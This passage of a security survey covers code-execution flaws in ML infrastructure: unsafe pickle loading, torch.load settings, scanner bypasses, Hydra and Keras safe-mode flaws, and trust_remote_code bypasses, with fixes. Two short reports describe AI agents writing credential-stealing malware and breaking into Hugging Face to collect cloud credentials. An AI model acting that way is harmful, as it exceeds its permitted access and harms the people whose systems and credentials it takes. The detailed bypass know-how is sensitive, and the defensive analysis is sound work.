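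JSON does not show who sent a message, so anyone who can reach the socket can still send a well-formed message with false contents. For this reason, lucrbvi recommended adding authentication to LightLLM as well. Plain data can also do damage if the program handles it badly. Before version 0.30.0, a single malformed value in a request could crash vLLM if it was connected to LMCache, although the sender could not run code that way.

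**Msgpack** offers the same protection in a more compact form, but only if developers use it for plain data. The format lets them define extra types and supply their own code to decode them. In LMCache, that code called pickle, so a msgpack message could contain a pickle that the server loaded during decoding, before it checked the message's type. A reviewer who saw msgpack at the socket could easily miss the pickle call.

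In version 0.5.6, LMCache's developers removed pickle and allowed only a fixed list of types. They also changed the message format, so operators probably have to upgrade the cache server at the same time as the processes that use it.

CERT/CC tried to avoid that kind of disruption in the patch it proposed for SGLang. The patched program would try to read each message as msgpack and, if that failed, as a pickle, so components that had not yet switched could keep working. But the sender chooses the format, so an attacker could keep sending pickles. Orca considered this acceptable as a temporary measure because the same patch restricted the socket to localhost, where outsiders could not connect to it. The cache in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, had a similar default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2574* (2026) describes it as falling back to pickle until version 4.0.0 of LangGraph's checkpoint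 package.

NVIDIA fixed TensorRT-LLM by adding **message authentication** with a method called HMAC. The sender uses a secret key, shared with the receiver, to calculate a short code from each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the two codes differ. An attacker who redirects traffic on the local network cannot produce the right code without the key. The receiver must check the code before it unpickles anything, because a later check would come too late, as LMDeploy's type check did.

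HMAC requires few other changes to the program, because developers can keep sending any object. But anyone who obtains the key can run code on every machine that accepts it, and an attacker who breaks into one worker will probably find the key there. HOL also warns against relying on socket authentication alone in LMDeploy. Using pickle is safe only if everyone who passes the check can be trusted completely.

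**Changing the default engine**, as vLLM's maintainers did, spares them from rewriting code that they want to retire anyway. It doesn't help operators who stay on an old version or select the old engine, and it doesn't necessarily remove the code. The documentation for vLLM 0.13.0 still lists the `MessageQueue` class. Whether that version is vulnerable depends on which messages reach the class and how it decodes them, and developers who copy the file have to check this themselves.

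**Network isolation** is usually the quickest measure, and the only one available to an operator who is waiting for a patch. Red Hat recommends it for AITER, and JFrog recommended it for LMCache before version 0.5.6. It reduces the number of machines that can send a malicious message, but any machine that can still connect can run code on the server, so a firewall around the cluster doesn't help once an attacker controls a machine inside it.

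It is also easy to get wrong. LMCache's server listened only on localhost by default, so other machines could not reach it. But the project's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the server to every network interface, so operators who followed it lost that protection. The official packages also ran LMCache as root, the account with full control of the system, so an attacker would have gained that control inside the container. In version 0.5.6, the examples use localhost and the packages run under an ordinary account.

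vLLM's maintainers ran into two further difficulties. For CVE-2025-30202, a separate flaw in the socket that sends messages to other machines, they advised operators to let only other vLLM machines connect to the socket's port, as OSV (2025) records. The port number was random, so a firewall rule for one fixed port would not have worked.

The other problem came from PyTorch and affected even operators who had configured vLLM correctly. vLLM used a PyTorch component called TCPStore to connect processes, and operators could give it a private network address. According to the OSV advisory for CVE-2025-47277, TCPStore used that address only for outgoing connections and listened on every interface. vLLM's maintainers reported this to PyTorch, whose developers replied that it was intentional. vLLM now forces TCPStore to listen only on the private interface, and any other project that uses the component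 must do the same.

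## Checkpoints and adapters loaded as Python objects

A firewall does little against a malicious pickle in a downloaded model. The attacker never has to connect to the machine, because a user or an automated job downloads and opens the file. In many published cases, the program opens it with `torch.load`, the PyTorch function that reads saved checkpoints.

### What a checkpoint contains besides weights

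Training a large model can take weeks, and machines fail, so training programs save their progress regularly. To resume as before, a program needs more than the weights. Many optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, keep running averages of past adjustments for every weight, and without these the resumed run will differ from an uninterrupted one. The program also needs the number of completed steps, since it usually makes smaller adjustments towards the end.

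In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) write that developers save a model together with its architecture, settings and training arguments. PyTorch can also save the current training state and callbacks, which are functions that the training program calls at certain points. A developer can put all of this into one Python object and save it with `torch.save`, which uses pickle. Safetensors can't store the architecture or callbacks. Much of the rest is numbers and text that would fit in a plain data format, but developers would need extra code to convert it.

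Someone who only wants to run a model doesn't need the training state, but may download it anyway. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training arguments, although the original developers had released the weights in safetensors.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

When the `weights_only` setting of `torch.load` is on, the loader accepts only a short list of functions and classes from PyTorch, and stops with an error if the file refers to anything else. PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13, in November 2022, but left it off by default until version 2.6. Before then, a developer who called `torch.load` without specifying the setting got unrestricted pickle loading.

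The same line of code can therefore be dangerous on one machine and restricted on another. This matters for several vulnerabilities published in 2026, all of which involve calls to `torch.load` that omit the setting:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31214* (2026) concerns a script that shrinks checkpoint files.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) concerns the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which tests how well models withstand attacks.
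- Averlon's *CVE-2026-31238* concerns the model server of Ludwig, a machine-learning framework.

PyTorch 2.6 and later apply the restriction by default when the setting is omitted, so users of these programs with an up-to-date PyTorch should be much safer than the descriptions suggest. The severity scores don't reflect this. The checkpoint script has a score of 9.8 out of 10, although an attacker also has to get somebody to run it on a malicious file.

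### The same call in different kinds of program

Programs load checkpoints for many reasons, and each place that does so needs its own guard. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, for example, had the flaw in the code that loads an adapter chosen on a web page. These are three cases for which developers have written fixes:

| Project | Source | Sink | Missing guard | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-24357 | Checkpoint downloaded from Hugging Face | `torch.load` in the weight loader | Restricted loading was off | Version 0.7.0, but only with PyTorch 2.6.0 or later |
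| Transformers4Rec, CVE-2025-23298 | Checkpoint used to resume training or deploy a model | `torch.load` in the function that restores the saved state | No limit on what the file could name | Loader that accepts only approved classes |
| ZenML, CVE-2026-68772 | File in a store shared by several users | Loading function of cloudpickle, an extension of pickle | No check on the file before loading | Patch written; versions up to 0.94.6 affected |

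MITRE's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) reports the flaw in the code **vLLM** uses to read a model's weights. The original advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-rh4j-5rhw-hr54* (2025), notes that most models now use safetensors. That makes an accident less likely but does little to stop an attacker, who can choose the format of the model they publish.

In January 2025, vLLM's maintainers fixed the flaw by turning on restricted loading. Three months later it emerged that restricted loading itself had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434. According to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), a malicious file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only=True`. OSV records that the person who reported the flaw pointed out that PyTorch's documentation called this mode safe, so developers had turned it on to protect themselves.

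GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) confirms that vLLM's fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw vllm* lists every vLLM version below 0.8.0 as affected, presumably because later versions require a newer PyTorch. An operator who upgraded vLLM to 0.7.0 but did not upgrade PyTorch could still be running a vulnerable PyTorch version.

Transformers4Rec is an NVIDIA library for building recommendation systems. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, explains that its function for restoring saved models used `torch.load` with no safety settings. Developers often assume that checkpoints are safe, and an automated training system may load them without anyone looking at them first. If that system has full control of the machine, any code an attacker has put in a checkpoint will run with the same control.

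Girnus's team at the security company Trend Micro reported the flaw on 22 May 2025, and the advisory came out on 13 August. NVIDIA's developers wrote their own list of approved classes instead of using PyTorch's, probably because the saved training state includes objects that PyTorch's list excludes. Such lists are easy to get wrong. Applegate and Kellas cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which 25% of the projects examined had their own restricted loaders that were insecure.

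ZenML runs machine-learning work as a series of steps and saves each step's result in a store, where later steps and other users can load it. MITRE's *ZenML 0.94.6 Remote Code Execution via CloudpickleMaterializer* (2026) describes how someone with write access to the store could replace a saved result with a malicious file. Code in that file would then run on the machine of whoever loaded the result next.

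The trust boundary here is between people who share a store, and a team may not think of its own saved results as outside data. The attacker needs write access and must wait for someone to load the file, which helps explain why the severity score is 8.5 rather than close to 10. PyTorch's safer default doesn't help, because ZenML loads these files with cloudpickle. Two other common formats, dill and joblib, also extend pickle, as Casey and colleagues note. Searching a project only for `torch.load` will miss all three formats.

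In 2025, GitHub Security Lab reported the same flaw in five places in **GPT-SoVITS**, a voice-cloning and text-to-speech program. In each, a user's choice of model reached `torch.load` without adequate safeguards. Each path received its own CVE, and fixing one would have left the other four open.

The lab asked the project for a security contact in March 2025 and again in May, then requested CVEs in June under its 90-day disclosure policy. No patched version was available when one of the five became public, according to SecAlerts' *CVE-2025-49841*. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026), published on 30 November, describes another unsafe deserialisation flaw in GPT-SoVITS, in the interface through which other programs set the model. An attacker can exploit it without logging in. There is no known fix, and OffSeq knows of no attacks.

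PyTorch's safer default also covers calls that nobody has reviewed, but not those where a developer has explicitly turned the restriction off.

### Why projects switch the restriction off

Restricted loading rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories in their sample. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a name that PyTorch's list does not allow. Users downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in one month. The 36 disallowed names included many from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

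Models for Flair, a text-analysis library, contain objects of Flair's own classes. These aren't on PyTorch's list of allowed classes, so none of the 18 Flair models the researchers tested would load with the restriction on. Flair's maintainers therefore turned the restriction off inside the library's loading function. A user who calls that function gets unrestricted loading even with the latest PyTorch, and may never find out.

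Maintainers do this for understandable reasons. If a library update stops everyone's models from loading, users complain the same day, whereas most will never encounter a malicious file. PyTorch lets users add names to the list, but then they have to decide whether each one is safe, and someone who just wants to label the places mentioned in a text is unlikely to know.

One popular flair model also triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner. Kellas and colleagues established that it was harmless by reading its instructions and checking them against the library's source code, which few users will do for every model they download.

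### A separate policy for each library

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, automates this check. It works out what a harmless model from a given library could need, and blocks everything else. The program that created a model is rarely public, so PickleBall analyses the library's source code instead.

PickleBall starts from the class of object that the user expects to receive, such as flair's text tagger. If the class has its own method for rebuilding saved objects, PickleBall records the function that the method relies on. Otherwise it records the class itself and looks up what types of object the class contains, which for a tagger might include a neural network and a dictionary of labels. PickleBall then examines each of those types in the same way until it finds no new ones.

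This produces a list of the names that a pickle may import and a much shorter list of the functions that it may call. A modified version of Python's pickle module enforces both lists during loading.

The analysis inevitably misses some names, because Python allows a program to attach new data of any type to an existing object. If a file imports a name that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder that does nothing and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Without this, 12 of the flair models would have failed to load. They contained leftover information about their training that the analysis had missed but that was not needed to run them.

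The researchers compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loading and with two scanners that flag known dangerous behaviour. ModelScan reads a file without loading it. ModelTracer, by Casey and colleagues, loads the file and monitors the file's behaviour.

| Tool | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
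| PyTorch's restricted loading | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

Both restricted loaders stopped every malicious model, and PickleBall accepted 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch. The improvement came from four of the 16 libraries; for 11 others, both loaders accepted every model. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models and 10 of 14 from the audio library PyAnnote, where PyTorch loaded none. It did much worse with YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, two libraries for recognising objects in images. It loaded 19 of their 63 models, mostly because those models refer to the same class by different names. With the speech library MeloTTS, it failed on two models that PyTorch could load.

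PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in the test, but none was designed to defeat it. Earlier researchers had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall's policies also allow far more than the models require. The flair models used 34 names, but the policy for flair allowed 1,186 and let 62 of the listed functions be called. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do damage. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule it out.

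PickleBall analyses a library in less than 30 seconds and barely slows down loading, but the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the libraries before their analysis tool could handle them. Somebody also has to repeat the analysis when a library changes. Kellas and colleagues suggest that maintainers could do this for each release and publish the policy with the library, so that users don't have to.

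### Why scanners can misread a file

Hugging Face's scanners protect users without any effort on their part, but a scanner can only detect what its developers anticipated. ModelScan missed nine malicious models, most of which called functions that were not on its list of dangerous functions. ModelTracer missed 40, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

A scanner can also fail because it parses a file incorrectly. Python comes with three programs that interpret pickles. The original, written in Python, and a faster version, written in C, both load objects. The third, `pickletools`, lists a file's instructions without running them, and scanners such as Picklescan and ModelScan depend on it. Pickle has no official specification, so if the three programs interpret a file differently, no document establishes which one is right. A scanner might then approve a file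 that runs malicious code when a user loads it.

Applegate and Kellas built PickleFuzzer to find such disagreements. It generates random but valid pickles, gives each one to all three programs, and compares whether they report an error and what they hold in memory at the end. It does not need a specification, because any difference shows that at least one program behaves unexpectedly.

PickleFuzzer found 14 disagreements, four of which could let a malicious file past a scanner. Researchers had already found malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited this kind of disagreement. Applegate and Kellas reported all 14 to the Python Software Foundation, and six fixes were out by the time they published. A fix in Python helps a scanner only once its operator installs it. Because PickleFuzzer tests random files, it can't rule out further disagreements.

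Restricted loaders largely avoid this problem because they check each name as they load it, so no separate program can interpret the file differently. They can still have bugs, as CVE-2025-32434 showed. A scan is a useful additional check, but a clean result is not a good reason to turn off restricted loading.

### How much pickle is still in use

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues collected the most recent detailed figures on pickle's use. Users were downloading popular repositories containing pickle files about 2.1 billion times a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. Much of that increase probably reflects the growth of Hugging Face itself, since the number of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads rose from 2,296 to 16,661 over roughly the same period.

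The 2.1 billion figure also overstates the risk. Most of these downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and Hugging Face's library loads safetensors when possible. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. So a developer who refuses to load pickles would have to do without many well-known models, or convert them first.

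In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched GitHub for code that named any of 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models, taken from a database run by the security company Protect AI. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories. They also found 419 models that other people had derived from flagged ones, and more than 1,200 Hugging Face applications that used them.

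One flagged sentiment-classification model appeared in 449 repositories. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and other developers had trained 24 models from it. Five repositories distributed it inside ready-made software packages for production use.

The 449 projects were not necessarily running malicious code. The database covers hidden changes to a model's behaviour as well as unsafe loading, and scanners sometimes flag harmless models, as the flair example shows. A project that mentions a flagged model may also load a safetensors copy instead of the flagged file.

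Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how developers used the flagged models. They left out test files, which might load a suspicious model on purpose. The recurring code patterns they extracted included no attempt to verify where a model came from or to check its contents. Developers often relied on the loading library's default settings or turned its protections off. Some projects may check their models elsewhere, for example before copying them to an internal server, and a study of the files that name the model would miss this. But if most projects rely on defaults, their protection depends largely on their installed version of PyTorch and the choices of library maintainers such as flair's.

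## Code run from model configuration, repositories and formats described as safe

Storing weights in safetensors avoids pickle, but the program still relies on the repository's configuration file to know which layers to build. Some libraries let this file specify a Python class by name, then look up the name and call whatever they find, using arguments from the same file. Anyone who can edit the configuration can name a function that the library's developers never meant to expose. The attacker can then run code as they could with a malicious pickle, even though every file in the repository contains only data.

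### What safetensors leaves out

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a safetensors file holds weights and one JSON object of metadata. The metadata values must be text, so they cannot directly hold the nested settings that describe a model's structure. Developers keep those settings in a separate file, typically called `config.json`, or convert them to text and store them in the metadata.

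Hugging Face's core libraries handle `config.json` cautiously. They accept only simple values such as numbers and text, and pass them to classes that are fixed in the library's own code. This works only for designs the library already knows. For new ones, Hugging Face lets other developers plug in their own model classes and, if they want, their own functions for decoding particular settings. The safety of the whole arrangement then depends on those functions. (Some model files also include prompt templates, which carry an injection risk of their own.)

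### Three libraries that passed metadata to Hydra

In January 2026, Unit 42 reported flaws in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for developing models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, a time-series forecasting library; and FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed metadata from model files to `instantiate`, a function in the configuration library Hydra.

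Developers use `instantiate` to build an object of a class named in a configuration. But it will call any Python callable, including the functions that make pickle dangerous. Unit 42 thinks the developers of the three libraries overlooked this.

Metadata reached the vulnerable code differently in each library. A NeMo model is an archive with a settings file next to the weights, and NeMo passed those settings to Hydra before building the model. The flaw had probably existed since 2020, and by January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in this format. Uni2TS works only with safetensors, and its flaw was in a function that decoded one setting from `config.json`.

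FlexTok also works only with safetensors. It could read its settings from `config.json` or from the metadata inside the safetensors file. It decoded the metadata with a Python function that accepts only plain values, such as lists and numbers, and doesn't run code. FlexTok then passed the decoded settings to Hydra, which runs code.

These flaws fit Dong and colleagues' definition of variants. In each, the attacker controls a downloaded file, the file's metadata reaches the same Hydra function, and no check limits what that function can call. Unit 42 reports no copying between the projects, and a shared component that is easy to misuse is enough to explain the similarity.

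There may be many more cases. In October 2025, Unit 42 identified over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. Those libraries are worth checking, but it is unclear how many are vulnerable, since a library may use Hydra only for settings that its users write themselves. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious model that exploited the three flaws.

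### Checking the name or checking the object

Palo Alto Networks notified all three teams in April 2025. Their repairs all rely on lists of what Hydra may call, but the lists work differently:

| Library | Fixed | What the repair checks |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo, CVE-2025-23304 | Version 2.3.2 | The name, against allowed packages; then the imported object's class and the module it came from |
| Uni2TS, CVE-2026-22584 | 31 July 2025 | The module, against an allowed list |
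| FlexTok | June 2025 | The class, against an allowed list |

The obvious alternative, a list of forbidden names, is much weaker. Whoever writes it has to think of every dangerous function in Python and in any other library the user might have installed. One function can also have several names, because when a Python module imports a function, other programs can usually reach it through that module too. A check that only compares text will therefore accept a dangerous function under a name that isn't on the list.

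NeMo's developers dealt with this by checking the object after importing it. Python records where a function or class was defined, so a function from outside the allowed modules fails the check, whatever name the attacker used. NeMo still has to check the name first, because importing a module runs its code. It also repeats both checks for every object described inside another.

FlexTok's list of classes is narrower than a list of modules, because a module may contain functions the developers did not consider when they allowed it. FlexTok's documentation now also warns that loading a model can execute text stored in its files, and advises users to load models only from sources they trust.

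Hydra's maintainers started with a list of forbidden names. No release included the list when Unit 42 published its report. Hydra 1.3.4 does, according to *CVE-2026-68508*, CERT.hr's entry for the identifier that Hydra itself received in August 2026. Upgrading to 1.3.4 may well clear the security alert, but the maintainers warn in Hydra's *Execution whitelist* that the list "must not be relied on as a security boundary."

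An operator's risk depends on the program that uses Hydra. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) notes that Hydra is not a network service, so an attack is possible only through an application that passes it an untrusted configuration.

The longer-term fix is a list of allowed targets. Hydra 1.4 warns developers whose code calls `instantiate` without one, and from version 1.5 they will have to supply a list or explicitly turn the checks off. The list has to come from the program's own code, since an attacker could change a list stored in the configuration.

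Hydra's *Instantiate target whitelist* suggests that framework developers allow their framework's classes and that application developers add their own. It also advises against broad entries, because an entry that allows everything under a package name also allows any modules that other installed software adds under that name. According to Hydra's *Restricted targets*, Hydra does not restrict what an allowed function does once it runs.

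### Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in two formats that their developers promoted as secure. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as an archive containing a JSON description. Its `safe_mode` setting, which is on by default, blocks Lambda layers containing Python code from the model's author. Skops saves models made with scikit-learn, a library for more traditional machine learning. Skops lists any untrusted object types and won't load the model until the user approves them.

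The researchers read the source code of both libraries and found six flaws, each of which let a model file run code:

| Library and CVE | What the safeguard missed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | The description could present a function from outside Keras as a layer | Version 3.9 allows only listed modules |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9906 | A model could use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | Keras also checks the type of each imported object and blocks some functions |
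| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, and users got no warning | Version 3.11.3 applies it to those files |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | The user approved a type, but the file could reach other things through it | Version 0.12.0 checks the actual object and shows the user more detail |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked a field that its loader then ignored | Version 0.12.0 accepts only one value in that field |
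| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | The tool that writes a model's information page silently used a pickle-based loader for some files | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

CVE-2025-9906 shows how a list of allowed modules can fail. After CVE-2025-1550, Keras accepted little besides its own modules, but the researchers bypassed this restriction using functions in those modules. The maintainers responded by checking the type of the imported object, much as NeMo's developers do.

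Google's security team initially declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability. It told the researchers, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection," and argued that a truly safe mode isn't possible in Python because "models are code." Keras's maintainers fixed the problem anyway.

Digregorio and colleagues reach a slightly different conclusion, which seems right: the risk depends less on the file format than on how much a file can describe. ONNX, for example, describes a model as a series of operations from a limited set, which leaves an attacker far fewer options. It works well for running a finished model but is much less flexible for training one. Keras and Skops can restore nearly everything, so their safety depends on developers getting the checks right for every kind of object.

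Hugging Face's scanners did not reliably detect files that exploited the flaws. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded their test files several weeks after the CVEs became public. One scanner recognised the file for CVE-2025-1550, so the hub labelled it unsafe. But the hub labelled the files for CVE-2025-54413 and CVE-2025-54412 "Safe", because none of its scanners supported the Skops format. It also marked harmless Keras models as unsafe if they contained a Lambda layer, and users who see a few of these false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

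The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, showing them short pieces of loading code and asking how comfortable they would be running each one. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average comfort rating from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 and reduced the number of people worried about code execution from 44 to eight. PyTorch's restricted loading raised the average less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Thirty-nine respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans files.

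Digregorio and colleagues take this as evidence that security claims give users too much confidence. However, users can reasonably feel more comfortable with safe mode on, since it does block the easiest attack. Showing people two pieces of code that differ only in a setting called "safe" also encourages them to rate one higher. It is more worrying that so few still thought code could run at all. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures mean little for developers in general.

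Fixes also reach users slowly. After Keras 3.9 came out, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

### The consent setting

Some repositories openly include Python code. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run it only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. When it is off, loading should stop with an error message containing instructions to inspect the code and turn the setting on if the user accepts it.

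The setting records the user's decision but does not make the code safer. In discussions that Siddiq and colleagues collected, many developers believed the setting only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed revision of a repository. Developers also complained that the setting didn't work with some hosting services, or asked for their model's code to be added to the official library so that they wouldn't need the setting.

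Attackers can simply rely on users to turn on the setting that lets a model repository's code run. In November 2026, JFrog found a supposed Llama model on Hugging Face whose Python files stole passwords and keys from anyone who loaded it with the setting on. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent made the malware and tested it on its own machine, which published the agent's own credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

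### Code that arrived without consent

The setting is useful only if every way of loading the repository's code goes through the check. In 2026, researchers published several cases where code could bypass the check in Transformers and in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio.

CVE-2026-4372 is a flaw in the Transformers library. A downloaded configuration could make the library run code from the hub even when the user had not consented to it. Underhill (2026) reported the flaw in June in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*. Pluto Security, which found it, gives a full account in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

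Transformers copied every field of a model's configuration into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these fields selected the code for part of the model's calculations and could refer to a package on the hub, which Transformers downloaded and imported without checking for consent. The maintainers had written code to remove the field when saving a configuration, but not when reading one.

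The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had installed the optional kernels package. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions during the 27 weeks before the fix. Kernels had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time, so the first figure greatly overstates the number of vulnerable machines. Neither figure is a count of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security argues that the need for kernels concentrated the risk on valuable production systems. That may be true, but it must also have protected many people.

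Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, less than two weeks after the report. It blocks two internal fields by name and requires consent for any such package from outside Hugging Face's own collection. The consent requirement is more important because it still works if an attacker finds another way to select a package. Users had little reason to upgrade quickly, because the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line, with no severity, and the CVE appeared 81 days after the fix. By then, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

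Another record from June, OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), concerns the Transformers code that loads LightGlue models. The downloaded configuration could override the user's refusal. The record lists only version 5.2.0 as affected.

A third flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-80047, is less serious because it lets an attacker's file onto the disk but does not run it. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 can download and save a repository's Python file before checking for consent. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published the note on 1 September. It advised users to avoid the affected feature with untrusted repositories and to clear unexpected files from the library's cache.

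### One misplaced check in diffusers

The three diffusers CVEs, which the security company Zafran described in July, involve five ways around the same check. Diffusers checked for consent while downloading a repository, but imported the code in a later step. As Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, explain, an attack could succeed whenever the later step found code that the check had missed:

- **CVE-2026-44827:** The two steps used different rules to decide whether a repository contained custom code. A repository could pass the check and still have its code imported.
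- **CVE-2026-45804:** Diffusers downloaded the configuration and the other files in separate requests. Somebody who changed the repository between the two could add code after the check. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker would have to change a popular repository repeatedly and hope that some users downloaded it at the wrong moment.
- **CVE-2026-44513:** This covers three cases. The model and the code could come from different repositories, in which case diffusers checked only the model's. If the model was already on the user's disk, diffusers skipped the download step and with it the check, whether the code came from the hub or from the local copy.

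In diffusers 0.38.0, Hugging Face moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, which all five routes must pass through. This was better than fixing the routes one at a time, because any further route to the import would have needed its own check. Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged.

Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaw long before the July publicity. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, dates it to 1 May. Zaban and Shani also say that CVE-2026-45804 became public on 20 May, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) gives its publication date as 15 July. An operator who relied on the GCVE record would have learned of the flaw about eleven weeks after the fix.

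Zaban and Shani compare these flaws with a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A malicious dataset ran code in the company's data-processing system, and the intruder then collected credentials for the company's cloud services. OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets. The break-in did not involve the diffusers flaws, but it did cause serious damage through repository content that software had treated as passive data.

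### Custom code on five platforms

Besides counting custom code on Hugging Face, Siddiq and colleagues examined four other platforms (OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub) and ran automatic tools to look for problems in the code. On the three large platforms, they counted a repository as having custom code if it carried the relevant tag or contained a file with a name that loading libraries look for.

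Many repositories also contain scripts that never run when someone loads the model. The researchers therefore started from the files that the library imports first and traced which other code these could reach. This reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009. They then ran three static analysers, programs that examine code without running it. The last three columns show the share of custom-code repositories with at least one warning:

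| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None |

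The counts of custom code are more useful because they show that users can avoid running such code for the great majority of models on the large platforms, though not necessarily for the newest designs. A total across platforms would probably count some models twice, because OpenCSG copies repositories from elsewhere.

The warnings are much harder to interpret. On OpenCSG, Bandit flagged nearly a third of the repositories and CodeQL one in 200, so the tools measure different things. About 78% of Bandit's warnings on Hugging Face were about `assert`, an ordinary Python statement that stops a program if a condition is false. Over 98% of CodeQL's were about comparisons whose timing might reveal something about a secret value. Semgrep's were more relevant, with many about unsafe deserialisation or executing text as code, but its most frequent warning was about using NumPy in PyTorch code.

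Siddiq and colleagues also used a tool called YARA to search for known signs of malware, and it flagged 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories. Most matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and the researchers do not present them as evidence of malicious code.

The study justifies its use of Bandit by citing earlier work that measured the tool's precision at 90.79%. But a statement that Bandit correctly flags as risky may not be exploitable. That depends on who controls the data that reaches the statement, which the study didn't establish for the flagged repositories. The tracing also has gaps, because Python programs can choose what to import while they run.

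More fundamentally, these tools are designed to find mistakes, while the main danger of custom code is a malicious author. Such an author doesn't need to plant an unsafe pickle call to exploit later, because the user has already agreed to run whatever code the repository contains. Code that steals passwords may therefore trigger no warnings, while harmless code can trigger dozens.

The platforms offer limited protection. In October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five with documented automatic scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution before accepting it, which is feasible for 16 repositories but would be impractical for two million. None of the five provided a comprehensive sandbox, an isolated environment where custom code could run without access to the user's files and passwords.

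## Injection through web forms, dataset tools, prompt templates and database queries

In AI infrastructure, researchers have found injection flaws in training tools, database connectors, chat templates and the saved state of agents. Users who turn on `trust_remote_code` at least have a chance to find out that they are running someone else's code, whereas users can trigger an injection flaw without warning by filling in a form, opening a dataset or deleting a document.

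### Web forms that start commands

Training can take days, so a training framework's web interface often starts the job as a separate program. A simple way to do this is to build a command from the form values and pass it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If the interface inserts a form field into the command without checking it, anyone who can open the page may be able to run their own commands on the server.

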